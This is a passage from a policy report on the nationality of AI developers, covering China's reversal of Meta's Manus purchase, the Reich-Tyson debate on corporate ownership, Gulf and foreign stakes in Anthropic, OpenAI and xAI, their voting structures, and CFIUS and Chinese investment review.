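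China's government keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. It added recommendation algorithms in August 2020, while the Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok. The export rules cover transfers through investment and technical cooperation as well as sales. A founder who wants to move a Chinese start-up abroad may therefore need permission to take its technology along.

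### Manus

Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as market research and coding with little supervision, became the main test of these powers. It was built on other companies' models and isn't a frontier model itself, but its history shows what happens when a Chinese AI company tries to leave the country.

The Chinese start-up Butterfly Effect launched Manus in 2025. After a funding round led by the American venture capital firm Benchmark, the company moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy it for about $2 billion.

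Chinese regulators began reviewing Meta's purchase of Manus in January 2026, although Chambers and Partners points out that the buyer was a Delaware company and the company operating Manus was registered in Singapore. In March the authorities restricted two of Manus's co-founders from leaving the country, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*.

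On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, announced that its security review office had prohibited Meta's acquisition of Manus and ordered the parties to undo it. The one-sentence announcement, which Xinhua published in English as *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026), gave no reasons. In *The Meta-Manus deal*, Zhou (2026) thinks this is probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign acquisition in China's AI sector under the 2021 review rules.

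By then Meta had completed the purchase and put the technology into some of its products. A person briefed on Beijing's thinking told the Financial Times that a finished deal was hard to unwind and that the order was mostly a warning. But the parties did unwind the deal. In August Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026) reported that Tencent, the Chinese internet company, and other original shareholders were buying Manus back from Meta. Manus formally resumed independent operations on 1 September, according to Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*, and its founders still run it.

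On 8 October Manus's parent company announced it had raised more than $500 million. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) names Boyu Capital and IDG Capital as the lead investors and Tencent as another investor. Manus is still based in Singapore. La Gazette France's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars* reports that the two co-founders attended a product launch in Singapore in September, and that the company is setting up teams to make products for "the national market", presumably China.

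Beijing had several ways to put pressure on the parties. The 2021 rules cover foreign investment made directly or indirectly in China, where Manus began. The Global Times cites reports that Manus had drastically cut its Chinese team and stopped all services in China. But IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*, citing the New York Times, puts Manus's development teams in Beijing and Wuhan at the time of the deal. Officials could also stop the co-founders from leaving China, and Meta sells a lot of advertising to Chinese exporters. Nobody outside the negotiations knows which of these mattered most.

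Beijing stopped an American company from owning Manus, but Manus kept its Singapore base. Duncan Clark, who runs the consultancy BDA China, therefore overstated the case when he concluded that "if you start in China, you stay in China". In June, The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) reported that Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, which would tie it more closely to the country.

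### Hard cases for the test

Manus and TikTok show that two governments can compel the same company. For TikTok, it helps to distinguish control over the whole company from control over its local business. Congress could threaten to shut ByteDance out of the American market, but it couldn't tell it how to run Douyin in China, something Beijing can do. By this test ByteDance is Chinese, whatever the nationality of its shareholders.

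Google DeepMind is a harder case because two governments have power over it. The US government can give orders to Alphabet, which owns the laboratory and its models. The British government can give orders to its staff and offices in London, and can block some transfers of technology under the National Security and Investment Act 2021. If the orders conflicted, Alphabet would probably obey the US government because it has far more to lose in the United States, but its London staff would still be subject to British law.

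Moving abroad weakens a government's hold on a company, but slowly. A company can probably escape if it leaves when it has only three founders and an idea, but once it has engineers, investors and technology, the old government can obstruct the move. American companies would face the same problem. If Anthropic tried to move to Switzerland, Commerce could send it another letter forbidding it to take the weights along. That letter would have a stronger legal basis than the June one, since sending weights abroad looks much more like an export than answering a question does.

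The test works better if "can" in the definition means "can in practice" rather than "can lawfully", since a few weeks without a model could matter a great deal in a crisis. In that sense, the June directive is strong evidence, because Anthropic obeyed within hours while saying publicly that the order was wrong. The directive proves little about lawful power, because its legality is doubtful.

The American and Chinese governments can both stop a company at short notice, but an American company has a better chance of getting the order reversed. In August 2026 a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally in punishing Anthropic over their separate dispute, Fortune (2026) reported. The ruling came about six months after the dispute broke out, and the government was expected to fight it. In China, the Foreign Investment Law makes security review decisions final, which lawyers generally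 read as ruling out an appeal.

Allied governments have much weaker powers over the models they use. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models for the government, had worked with Anthropic on Fable's safeguards before the launch, yet the 12 June letter made no exception for Britain. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy, and that France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Britain could have fined Anthropic for something it did in Britain, but could not make it keep serving British users against an American order.

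Open-weight models offer these governments some protection, since a foreign government can't switch off copies that run on users' own computers. The protection covers only models the developer has already published. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Beijing could restrict later generations of Chinese models, so a country that relies on them would keep its current version but might never receive the next one.

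## Whether a country should care who owns its companies

One country's government may be able to give a company orders while another country's residents gain most from its work. If an American fund owns a laboratory in Toronto, U.S. officials can pressure the laboratory through the fund, but the salaries go to people who live in Canada. A company's nationality could therefore also mean the country whose residents benefit most from it.

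Americans argued about this a lot around 1990, when Japanese car makers were opening factories in the United States and American companies were moving production to Asia. The best-known exchange was between Robert Reich, then at Harvard, and Laura Tyson, an economist at Berkeley. Both later worked for President Clinton, Reich as labour secretary and Tyson as chief economic adviser.

### Reich's argument

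Reich set out his view in "Who Is Us?" (Harvard Business Review, 1990), and defended it a year later in The American Prospect, a magazine he co-founded. He compared two imaginary companies. One has American owners and an American headquarters, but most of its staff, research and complex manufacturing are abroad. The other has foreign owners and a foreign headquarters, but does much of its research and most of its manufacturing in the United States. He thought the foreign-owned company mattered more to America's economic future, for roughly these reasons:

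1. Economic policy should raise the living standards of the people who live in the country.
2. In the long run, living standards depend on how much value residents can add to the world economy through their work, and so on their skills.
3. A company builds those skills in the places where it does research, design and complex manufacturing.
4. Companies increasingly do this work outside the country of their owners.
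5. So the government should favour companies that train and employ Americans, whoever owns them.

Reich wanted policy to focus on workers because few people emigrate, while investors can send money wherever it earns the most. American trade officials were pressing Japan to accept Motorola's pagers and mobile phones, but Reich thought this did nothing for American workers because Motorola made these products mostly in Kuala Lumpur. He also wanted Sematech, a chip research consortium with public funding, to admit foreign companies that agreed to use the results in the United States.

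The second premise leaves out profits. If an American-owned company makes money in Malaysia, some of it goes to American shareholders and pension funds. Reich could reply that Americans can also buy shares in Toyota, so they don't need American companies to earn profits from abroad. This is true for people who own shares, but many people don't own any.

### Tyson's reply

Tyson's answer, *They Are Not Us*, also appeared in The American Prospect in 1991. She agreed with Reich about the goal and about investing in education and infrastructure, but thought his fourth premise was premature. In 1988, American multinationals had 78% of their assets, 70% of their sales and 74% of their employees in their American operations. They seemed to keep the better jobs there too. In manufacturing, pay per employee was about 17% higher in the American operations than in affiliates in other developed countries.

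Research was even more concentrated at home. American companies spent only 8.6% of their research and development budgets overseas in 1988, down from 9.4% in 1980. Management had not globalised much either, since only 12% of the 1,000 largest companies had a non-American on the board in 1990. She knew of virtually no real companies like the one Reich described, which was foreign-owned but had most of its staff in the United States.

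Her other arguments would hold even if such companies became common. She cited a study by Edward Graham and Paul Krugman that found foreign companies' American operations paid about as well, and did about as much research per worker, as domestic companies, though they imported about two and a half times as much. But she argued that in the long run a foreign company might drive out an American competitor that would have done more of its research in the United States. It might also gain power over its customers. Six Japanese companies dominated memory chips, and Tyson thought there was compelling evidence that Japanese firms had used their control of supply against American and European computer makers during a shortage in 1987 and 1988.

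Another argument is that some governments favour their own companies more than others do. Japanese companies could sell freely in the United States through their own distributors, while American companies had trouble selling in Japan even when they manufactured there. A country that ignores ownership while its rivals favour their own companies may lose good jobs. Governments also bargain over where companies put their factories. Tyson credited American limits on Japanese car imports with pushing Honda to build cars in the United States. She therefore wanted the government to keep the option of restricting companies whose home countries restrict American ones. She called this a dangerous departure from normal policy, however, and wanted it used sparingly.

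Finally, she thought foreign companies could never be interchangeable with American ones in defence, even if their American operations were identical. But she didn't want an all-American defence industry, which would be expensive and shut out good foreign technology. She worried more about depending on a few suppliers than about depending on foreigners.

### Reich's rejoinder and the 2005 rematch

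Reich called Tyson's home-share data a tautology, arguing that "American multinational" simply meant a company with most of its operations in America. This is too strong, because American statisticians count any American business that owns at least 10% of a business abroad as a US multinational, even if most of its staff are foreign.

He had a better objection to her claim that the home shares had risen since 1977. Many domestic companies opened their first foreign offices in those years, which added companies with very high home shares to the data. Suppose ten equally large multinationals each cut the share of their staff at home from 70% to 65%. If five more companies of the same size then become multinationals with 95% of their staff at home, the average rises from 70% to 75%, although no company moved jobs to America.

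Reich also noted that foreign affiliates earned a record 43% of American multinationals' total profits in the first half of 1990. He thought Tyson's comparisons with the whole economy were misleading because foreigners rarely own businesses such as taxi companies or hairdressers. Among industries that compete internationally, foreign companies already controlled about half of American consumer electronics and 70% of tyres.

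On monopoly, he replied that American companies also try to monopolise markets, and that competition law should deal with American and foreign companies alike. He accepted that some defence research should take place in the United States and employ Americans, but saw no reason to set looser requirements for American companies.

In 2005 the magazine asked both of them who had been right. Reich thought he had, if anything, understated the trend. By then Toyota was the second-largest car maker in the United States, and 48% of American imports came from American companies' own operations abroad. But he admitted a political mistake. He had wanted public investment to make up for what companies would no longer do for American workers, and had not foreseen that companies less dependent on those workers would use their influence to cut taxes, leaving less money for that investment.

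Tyson reported that in 2001 American multinationals did 77% of their production and 79% of their capital spending at home, and had 74% of their staff there. The production and capital spending shares had hardly changed since 1977, but the employment share had fallen from nearly 78%. This seems to conflict with her 1991 article, which reported that the employment share had risen since 1977, to 74% in 1988. Revised data or a change of definition might explain the difference, but the claim that jobs were returning to the United States looks doubtful. The finding that about three quarters of staff were at home is much more secure, because it appears in both articles.

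She ended by asking how American workers and their families would share the gains from globalisation. Her question is a problem for both of them, since a country can gain overall while most of its residents receive little of the money.

Buckley (2025), in *"Who is us?" revisited*, mostly agrees with Reich, arguing that governments should encourage investment that raises domestic productivity, whether or not the investor is foreign. He gives control and location more weight than ownership, and thinks "us" should include migrants and future generations. Including migrants matters for AI companies, which hire many of their researchers from abroad.

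### Where multinationals keep their research

The fullest evidence from the period is in *Multinationals and the U.S. Technology Base* (1994), by the Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised Congress. The agency's staff combined government statistics on trade, investment and research with interviews at companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. They concluded that multinationals spread production and marketing around the world but mostly develop their core technology at home.

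The office's chapter *Multinationals and the Location of Innovation* reports that foreign affiliates did 12.7% of American multinationals' manufacturing research in 1991, up from 8.7% in 1982. The office had no comparable data for European and Japanese companies, but thought their shares were similar or smaller. Much of the research abroad adapted products to local markets. Companies told the office that it took at least a decade to build a foreign research centre that could closely support local manufacturing. Computer research was among the most centralised kinds.

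Figures on research spending don't separate basic research from adapting a plug to local sockets. When a company buys a foreign competitor, the figures also count the competitor's laboratories as research abroad, even if no researchers have moved.

Later figures suggest that Tyson was right about the level and Reich about the direction, at least for a while. According to the US National Science Foundation's *R&D by Multinational Corporations*, American multinationals did at least 85% of their research at home every year from 1994 to 2004. So the overseas share rose from around 9% in the early 1980s to about 13% in 1991, and then stayed at or below 15% for at least a decade. (The figures don't cover exactly the same companies, so this comparison is rough.)

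Doremus, Keller and colleagues concluded more broadly in *The Myth of the Global Corporation* (1998) that home countries' policies and values still decisively shape the leading multinationals. They wrote that Japanese and German companies in particular kept a strong allegiance to national goals on investment and employment. The book is not independent confirmation of the 1994 findings, because all four authors had worked on the Office of Technology Assessment's report.

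Home bias may also change with politics. The business historian Geoffrey Jones has pointed out that before 1914 many companies had owners, managers and operations in different countries, and that governments paid little attention to their nationality until the First World War. A company's ties to its home country may be weak in peaceful decades and strengthen quickly when governments start to care, as they did in the Daimler case. None of these figures is about AI companies, and the newest is more than twenty years old.

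### An AI laboratory spread over three countries

Suppose an AI developer has its owners and headquarters in country A, nearly all its researchers in country B and its data centres in country C. Each year it takes in $10 billion, spends $2 billion on its 2,000 staff and $6 billion on data centres, and has $2 billion left as profit. Of the $6 billion, $4.5 billion pays for imported chips and other equipment, and $1.5 billion stays in C for electricity, land, building work and maintenance. These numbers are invented to make it easier to see who gets what.

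| Gain | A (owners) | B (researchers) | C (data centres) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wages | A few managers' salaries | Nearly all of the $2 billion | Building work, then a small maintenance staff |
| Skills | Running an AI company | Training and improving models | Building and powering data centres |
| Tax | Tax on profits, if the company reports them there | Income tax on high salaries | Property and energy taxes, minus any tax breaks |
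| Profit | Most of the $2 billion | Only what staff own in shares | None |
| Access to the models | Hard for other governments to cut off | Depends on A | Depends on A |
| Security | Can give the owners orders | Can regulate the staff and offices | Can shut down the machines |

The largest sum, the $4.5 billion for equipment, leaves all three countries and goes mostly to chip companies and their suppliers. A country that makes chips could earn more from this laboratory than A, B or C.

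The tax on profits is also less certain than the table suggests. The company will report much of its profit wherever it holds the rights to its models, which may be outside all three countries. Tax authorities generally expect the parts of a company to charge each other what unrelated companies would charge, but companies sell frontier models too rarely to establish a normal price.

Reich would advise B to treat the laboratory as one of its own, because it trains B's residents to do difficult work and pays them well, and A's ownership doesn't change that. He would be much less interested in C's data centres, because they train few people.

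Tyson would ask what the researchers would be doing otherwise. If half of them would have worked for a local AI company, B gains less than $2 billion, and it may have lost a company that would have kept its profits and its next research team at home. She would also ask whether A lets B's companies buy laboratories in A. Britain is roughly in B's position because Google owns DeepMind.

B's government can act on both ideas. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, Congress wrote both into the rules of the Advanced Technology Program, which subsidised industrial research. A foreign-owned company had to show that its participation would benefit the American economy, for example through research in the United States. Its home country also had to give American companies comparable opportunities and protect their intellectual property. B could subsidise the laboratory on similar terms.

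Those terms would not secure access. If A's government ordered the owners to stop serving foreigners, as the US government did to Anthropic in June 2026, B's researchers might lose access to a model they had built. C could cut the power, but the owners could run a copy of the weights elsewhere if they found enough chips.

### Where AI strains the terms of the debate

Reich and Tyson were mostly thinking of manufacturers. General Motors had more than 700,000 employees in 1990, so it made sense to ask where they worked. An AI developer can earn billions with a few thousand employees. Most people in B will never work for one, which weakens the case for judging a developer by the jobs it provides. Researchers who leave to start or join other local companies may matter more than the laboratory's own staff, but this is hard to measure.

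Small staffs and large revenues also make profits more important. If AI developers become as profitable as their investors hope, leaving profits out will be a bigger mistake than it was in 1990. But that doesn't prove Tyson right either, because she could assume that American companies had mostly American shareholders. A fund backed by Abu Dhabi made some of the gains on Anthropic's shares, though the company isn't based there.

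The old research statistics may mislead too. A chemical company spends most of its research budget on scientists and laboratories, which are usually in the same place. An AI developer may spend far more on computing than on researchers, so research spending by location could make C look like the centre of research although the people with the knowledge live in B. Around 1990, the European Community changed its rules to define a chip's origin as the place where the manufacturer carried out diffusion, a difficult step in making it. Tyson saw this as a way to reward companies for teaching Europeans the technology. A similar rule for AI, based on where a company trains its models, would reward C.

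Reich's measure also assumes that people's living standards come from their work. If an AI system in C does the bookkeeping for shops in B, the shops get cheaper bookkeeping and some of B's bookkeepers lose their jobs. His measure counts the bookkeepers' loss but not the savings for shop owners and their customers. Those savings could be a large part of the benefit that a country without AI companies gets from AI.

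Military use is the biggest difficulty for Reich's position. Both authors treated defence as a special case, which was reasonable when that case covered particular chips and components. An AI model that drafts a company's emails may also be able to find weaknesses in another country's networks, so the special case can now cover a developer's main product.

One remedy Tyson took from Graham and Krugman was to require foreign suppliers to license domestic companies to produce critical goods. This could work unusually well for AI, since B could ask for a copy of the model's weights to be kept on servers B controls. But A's government could forbid the transfer.

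## Foreign and Gulf investors in AI developers

Reich and Tyson argued about foreigners who owned whole companies. Foreign investors in American AI developers own much smaller stakes, and outsiders often can't tell how small. A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must name in its prospectus anyone who holds more than 5% of its voting shares. It doesn't have to name a fund that holds 2%, and OpenAI, which hasn't listed, doesn't have to publish a prospectus.

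### Who owns what

| Investor | Whose money | Developers and first known investment | Known size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MGX | Abu Dhabi | OpenAI (October 2024), xAI (December 2024), Anthropic (by February 2026) | Paper gain of about $20 billion on Anthropic |
| Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) | Qatar | xAI (December 2024), Anthropic (September 2025) | Undisclosed |
| HUMAIN | Saudi Arabia, through its Public Investment Fund | xAI (early 2026) | $3 billion |
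| GIC | Singapore | Anthropic (by September 2025) | Undisclosed |
| SoftBank | Private shareholders, mostly through the Tokyo exchange | OpenAI (2024) | About 13%, on SoftBank's own figures from early 2026 |

MGX has stakes in the widest range of AI developers. According to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026), its stakes in three leading developers make the United Arab Emirates the Gulf state with the most private money in the AI race. MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the country's national security adviser, so it is hard to think of MGX as an ordinary fund, even if it invests like one. Fitzgerald also names the Abu Dhabi Investment Council, another state investor, among Anthropic's backers.

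MGX hasn't published the size of its Anthropic stake, but its $20 billion gain gives a rough lower limit. Anthropic was worth around $2 trillion when trading opened, counting employees' options, so the gain equals about 1% of the company. The stake must be somewhat larger, because the gain leaves out what MGX paid. MGX may not be able to cash in its gain yet, since holders of more than 0.5% agreed not to sell for up to 365 days, according to The Tech Portal.

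xAI's investors became SpaceX shareholders in February 2026, when SpaceX bought xAI entirely with its own shares in a deal that valued the merged company at $1.25 trillion, according to The Next Web (2026). HUMAIN's $3 billion investment in xAI therefore became a stake of roughly a quarter of one percent in a rocket, satellite and AI company. MGX and QIA hold stakes in both Anthropic and xAI, so they are invested in both parties to a large compute contract. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month under that contract.

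SoftBank is by far the largest foreign holder on the list, and no state owns it. In February 2026 it agreed to put another $30 billion into OpenAI, which would bring its total to $64.6 billion.

The state funds' stakes look small beside those of American technology companies. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* reports that Amazon holds 14.7% of Anthropic and Google 13.7%. When Anthropic listed, it also sold $26 billion of shares privately to its suppliers, including TSMC of Taiwan.

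### Who votes

Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October 2026 and amended it several times before its shares began trading on 19 November. The amendments changed the numbers more than the structure. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* explains that the 2 November version filled in the third-quarter results and a table of contractual obligations that had been blank in every earlier draft. An amendment on 17 November listed Amazon's and Google's stakes in the company.

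Both companies hold non-voting Class N shares. Amazon's 14.7% stake in Anthropic makes up 33.9% of Class N, so Class N must be about 43% of all the stock. Nearly all of the rest is Class A, whose holders share 49.9% of the vote. A foreign fund with 2% of the company in Class A shares would therefore have about 1.8% of the votes, nearly in proportion to its stake.

The seven founders hold 50.1% of the vote but a much smaller share of the company. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists about 243 million shares for each of them, including some options, or roughly a tenth of the company together. Under the control test, Anthropic's nationality would depend on these seven people, two of whom grew up abroad (Jack Clark in Britain and Christopher Olah in Canada).

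The founders share control with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects four of the seven directors. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the prospectus in his newsletter thezvi, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if employees side with them, and that the trust will run the company once enough founders have left. When the Class F share eventually expires, ordinary shareholders, including foreign funds, will have more say on general matters, though still not over most of the board.

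Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, also compares Anthropic with the New York Times, where the Ochs-Sulzberger family owns shares that elect most of the directors and the public elects the rest. These arrangements protect founders and families from all shareholders alike. They were not designed to keep out foreign states, and they limit an Abu Dhabi fund in the same way as a Californian pension fund.

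At SpaceX, ordinary investors have even less say. Class A shares carry one vote each and Class B shares carry ten. According to investingLive (2026), Elon Musk holds 93.6% of Class B and 12.3% of Class A, giving him 85.1% of the votes. These percentages imply that all Class A shares together carry only about a tenth of the votes. If HUMAIN received Class A shares, its $3 billion bought roughly 0.05% of the votes.

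SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended prospectus, says Musk can choose a majority of the board through his Class B shares alone. Only Class B holders can remove him as chief executive or chairman. Pension fund overseers pointed out in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026) that he can be fired only if he votes against himself.

The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI because it can appoint and remove the directors of the business. It held about 26% of the shares after the October 2025 restructuring. SoftBank holds around half as much, but the published terms give it no right to appoint a director.

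### Anthropic's change of mind

In early 2024 the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX was selling its stake of about 8% in Anthropic. CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers, citing national security, but hadn't objected to Abu Dhabi. An investment vehicle belonging to Mubadala, the Abu Dhabi state fund, then bought the largest part, for about $500 million. Semafor describes Anthropic's refusal more broadly, as a decision not to take the region's money "on national security and moral grounds". By CNBC's account, an Emirati state fund was an early shareholder in Anthropic, though it bought its shares from FTX and not from the company.

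The reversal came in July 2025, when Wired published a message from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, telling staff that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He gave several reasons:

- The Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and without it Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier.
- Anthropic had wanted AI companies as a group to keep their distance from the Gulf, and had failed. Its rivals were taking the money, so refusing it only put Anthropic at a disadvantage.
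- Anthropic would seek purely financial investment, which he thought much less dangerous than building large data centres in the region.

He also gave arguments against the investment. It would probably enrich dictators, which he called a real downside. An investor who might join later rounds would gain some soft power, which could make it harder to refuse other requests. He proposed seeing how much money Anthropic could get without agreeing to such requests, and refusing any that came. He expected people to call the company hypocritical and thought they would be wrong.

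In May 2026 Anthropic published a policy paper arguing that "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment". Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, pointed out that the paper did not mention Abu Dhabi, an authoritarian monarchy that owns a stake in the company. He thought this showed Anthropic was as ethically flexible as its competitors.

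Even a shareholder with 1% or 2% and no way to win a vote gets some of the profit if Anthropic does well. If that shareholder is a state that would be on the wrong side by Anthropic's own argument, it can spend the profit on its security services. A defender could say that the paper is about who leads AI development, and such a shareholder doesn't seem to control anything, but that doesn't address where the money goes. Amodei more or less concedes this in his message and thought the investment was worth it anyway, which is a better defence than denying that there is a problem.

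The case for accepting money from MGX and QIA depends partly on how badly Anthropic needed it, and later figures complicate that case. According to thezvi, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion in total by the end of June 2026 and still had about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it had used less than $10 billion of what it raised. In hindsight, it could probably have paid its bills without the two funds.

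Amodei could reply that nobody knew in July 2025 how fast revenue would grow, and that cash is useful even when a company doesn't spend it. Suppliers are more willing to reserve years of computing capacity for a company with a large cash balance, and Anthropic has signed up for hundreds of billions of dollars' worth. These are good arguments for raising a lot of money, but weaker arguments that some of it had to come from the Gulf, since American investors and suppliers put in so much.

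### Influence without votes

Amodei's worry about soft power applies to every developer in the table. Investors who can't win a vote could still gain influence through a board seat, access to information, the company's need for more money, or requests to build something in their country. The evidence for these routes varies a lot.

A director sees a company's plans and can argue with its managers, even when other people hold the votes. Some large investors have seats on SpaceX's board. Hindustan Times' *The Secrets Revealed in SpaceX’s IPO Filing* names eight directors, including a Google executive and Antonio Gracias, whose firm Valor Equity Partners owns 7.3% of SpaceX, but none from a Gulf fund. None of the directors OpenAI announced at its restructuring represented MGX or SoftBank. At Anthropic, the founders' share determines who fills the three seats that the trust doesn't, so an investor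 gets a seat only if the founders or the trust want it to.

Private companies often give large investors financial figures and plans that the public doesn't see. According to filings in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told investors with access to confidential information that they would lose it if they took more than a passive stake in a rival. This shows that OpenAI worried about where the information might go. The same concern applies to MGX, which backs OpenAI and two of its rivals, though no public evidence shows that MGX passed anything on. Listing on a stock exchange reduces the problem, because a listed company publishes its results every quarter and generally can't give favoured shareholders important news early.

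The need for more money led to the clearest case of an investor setting terms. In the spring of 2025, the Japanese company SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion round for OpenAI, an American developer, but the round could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't finish changing its legal structure by the end of the year. OpenAI finished in October. It already wanted to restructure, and investors in its 2024 round had asked for much the same thing, so SoftBank's condition probably affected the timing of the change more than its direction.

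American investors set conditions too. Fortune (2026) reports that Google committed up to $40 billion more to Anthropic in April 2026, of which $30 billion depends on milestones. It also reports that a contract caps Google's stake at 15%.

Anthropic probably needs any one investor less now than it did in 2025. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026. The listing raised about $79 billion for the company and the private sale another $26 billion, bringing the total to about $237 billion, against $69.8 billion of commitments due within twelve months. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, Amodei said on the day of the listing that Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure" and that its stronger finances helped. But Anthropic also has about $895 billion of longer-term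 commitments. If revenue grows more slowly than it expects, it will need investors again and will be less able to refuse what they ask for.

It is hard to prove that Gulf investors require AI developers to build in the region, because a company that wants cheap power may choose the Gulf anyway. MGX invested in OpenAI in October 2024, and OpenAI announced a large data centre project in Abu Dhabi the following May. xAI and HUMAIN announced a Saudi data centre in November 2025, a few months before HUMAIN invested. Anthropic announced no data centre in Qatar when QIA invested in it. The first two cases suggest that investment and construction are linked, but the order of events varies and nobody has published a contract that ties one to the other.

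### American review of small stakes

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of several US government departments led by the Treasury, can also limit what foreign investors get. According to Elly Rostoum, writing for the think tank CEPA, President Ford created CFIUS in the 1970s amid fears that oil-exporting countries, largely in the Gulf, would use their new wealth to buy American companies.

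For decades CFIUS could review a deal only if it gave a foreigner control. By the late 2010s, officials worried more about Chinese investors who bought small stakes in start-ups and learned about their technology. An older study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that a fifth of the leading American AI start-ups had at least one Chinese investor, though only 5% of all investors in those start-ups were Chinese.

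In 2018 Congress let the committee review smaller stakes in companies that deal with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. A stake without control comes under review if it gives the foreign investor at least one of these:

- access to important technical information that isn't public
- a board seat, an observer's seat, or the right to nominate someone for either
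- a part in decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data, other than by voting its shares

No minimum percentage applies, so a fund with 1% and an observer's seat is covered, while a fund with 8% and none of these rights generally isn't. An investor that is at least 49% owned by a foreign government must notify the committee before taking 25% or more of the votes in such a company. The known Gulf stakes are far below 25%, although a separate duty to notify can apply when the company's technology needs an export licence.

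These rules give both sides a reason to keep an investment passive. A Gulf fund that asks for a board seat triggers a review that may take months and end in a refusal. The absence of Gulf directors is therefore weak evidence that Gulf states don't want influence, since the law would discourage them from asking for seats even if they wanted it.

The 2018 rules may not cover every AI developer. They can cover a company that holds health information on more than a million people, and many people tell chatbots about their health. Whether a developer qualifies through critical technology is harder to determine, because the definition depends on export controls. It includes technologies controlled under Section 4817, one of the two provisions behind the June 2026 letter to Anthropic. Anthropic's newest models were therefore arguably critical technology for CFIUS during the eighteen days before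 the Commerce Secretary withdrew the letter's requirement.

CFIUS can impose conditions, such as keeping foreign investors away from technical staff, or recommend that the president block a deal. It can also review past investments that nobody reported to it. In 2023 Bloomberg reported that the US government had made Prosperity7, the venture capital arm of the Saudi oil company Aramco, sell its shares in Rain AI, a Californian chip start-up that Altman had also backed. The committee must keep its cases confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether it has reviewed MGX's or QIA's stakes in AI developers.

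The American government also influences its companies' foreign investors. G42, the Abu Dhabi company that helped launch MGX, said in early 2024 that it had sold its Chinese holdings, including shares in ByteDance, while American officials were pressing it over its links to China. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 that April. President Trump made this a general approach in his investment policy memorandum of February 2025, in which he promised faster reviews to investors from allied countries who keep their distance from American adversaries. An Emirati fund that wants a share of OpenAI therefore has to give something up in China.

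Rostoum distinguishes financial from technological participation, since the law may bar a company from sharing controlled technology with a foreign investor even after the government has approved the investor's stake. She still worries that some capital reaches companies through funds that don't have to name their own investors. This capital is harder to check than the formal stakes in the table.

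### Foreign money in Chinese AI companies

Chinese AI companies take foreign money too, and some of it comes from the same states. In 2024 Prosperity7 joined a funding round of about $400 million for Zhipu, according to the Financial Times. One part of the Saudi state had therefore invested in a developer that Washington soon put on the Entity List, and another part, HUMAIN, later invested in xAI. Similarly, the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority was among the investors who committed in advance to buying shares in MiniMax, another Chinese AI developer, when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

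American investors also own stakes in Chinese AI developers, most visibly ByteDance and Alibaba. Global institutions own most of ByteDance, and Alibaba's shares trade in New York. SoftBank was Alibaba's largest shareholder for many years and has since sold nearly all of its stake and become OpenAI's largest foreign investor.

Foreign shareholders in Chinese AI developers have limited rights, much as they do in American ones. The Alibaba Partnership, made up mostly of senior managers, has the right to nominate a majority of Alibaba's directors, as Anthropic's trust elects a majority at Anthropic. Chinese law also restricts foreign ownership of many internet services. Companies get around this by having foreigners buy shares in a Cayman Islands company, which has contracts with the Chinese business instead of owning it. If Beijing decided not to enforce those contracts, foreign shareholders'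 votes would give them little say over the Chinese business.

The United States restricts American investment in Chinese AI developers more strictly than Gulf investment in American ones. Since January 2025, a Treasury rule has prohibited Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop AI models above a very high level of training compute, or for military or mass surveillance purposes. Americans must also report investments in developers of somewhat smaller models. Congress wrote the programme into law in December 2025. The rule generally exempts publicly traded shares, so an American fund can probably buy Zhipu shares on the Hong Kong exchange but might not be allowed to join a private funding round at Moonshot.

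Beijing's 2021 security review rules cover foreign investors who gain "actual control" of companies in important information technology. As with CFIUS, an investor with less than 50% of the shares can have control if its votes can strongly affect shareholders' or directors' decisions, or if it has some other way to influence the company's staffing, finances or technology. A passive fund with a few percent should not count as having control under this wording.

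The main test in 2026 was the order to undo Meta's purchase of Manus. The purchase was a complete takeover, so the order offers little guidance on how regulators would treat minority stakes. A foreign fund considering a 10% stake in Moonshot has to guess whether the regulators objected to an American owner, to Manus's move to Singapore, or to losing the technology. The fund could reasonably expect objections if it asked for a board seat.

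## Foreign staff in AI laboratories

A foreign researcher who owns no part of an AI developer may know exactly how it trains its models, which a foreign shareholder may never learn. Governments that fear losing technology therefore have reason to look at a company's staff as well as its shareholders. By mid-2026, American officials had reportedly considered denying foreign employees any access to the most capable models.

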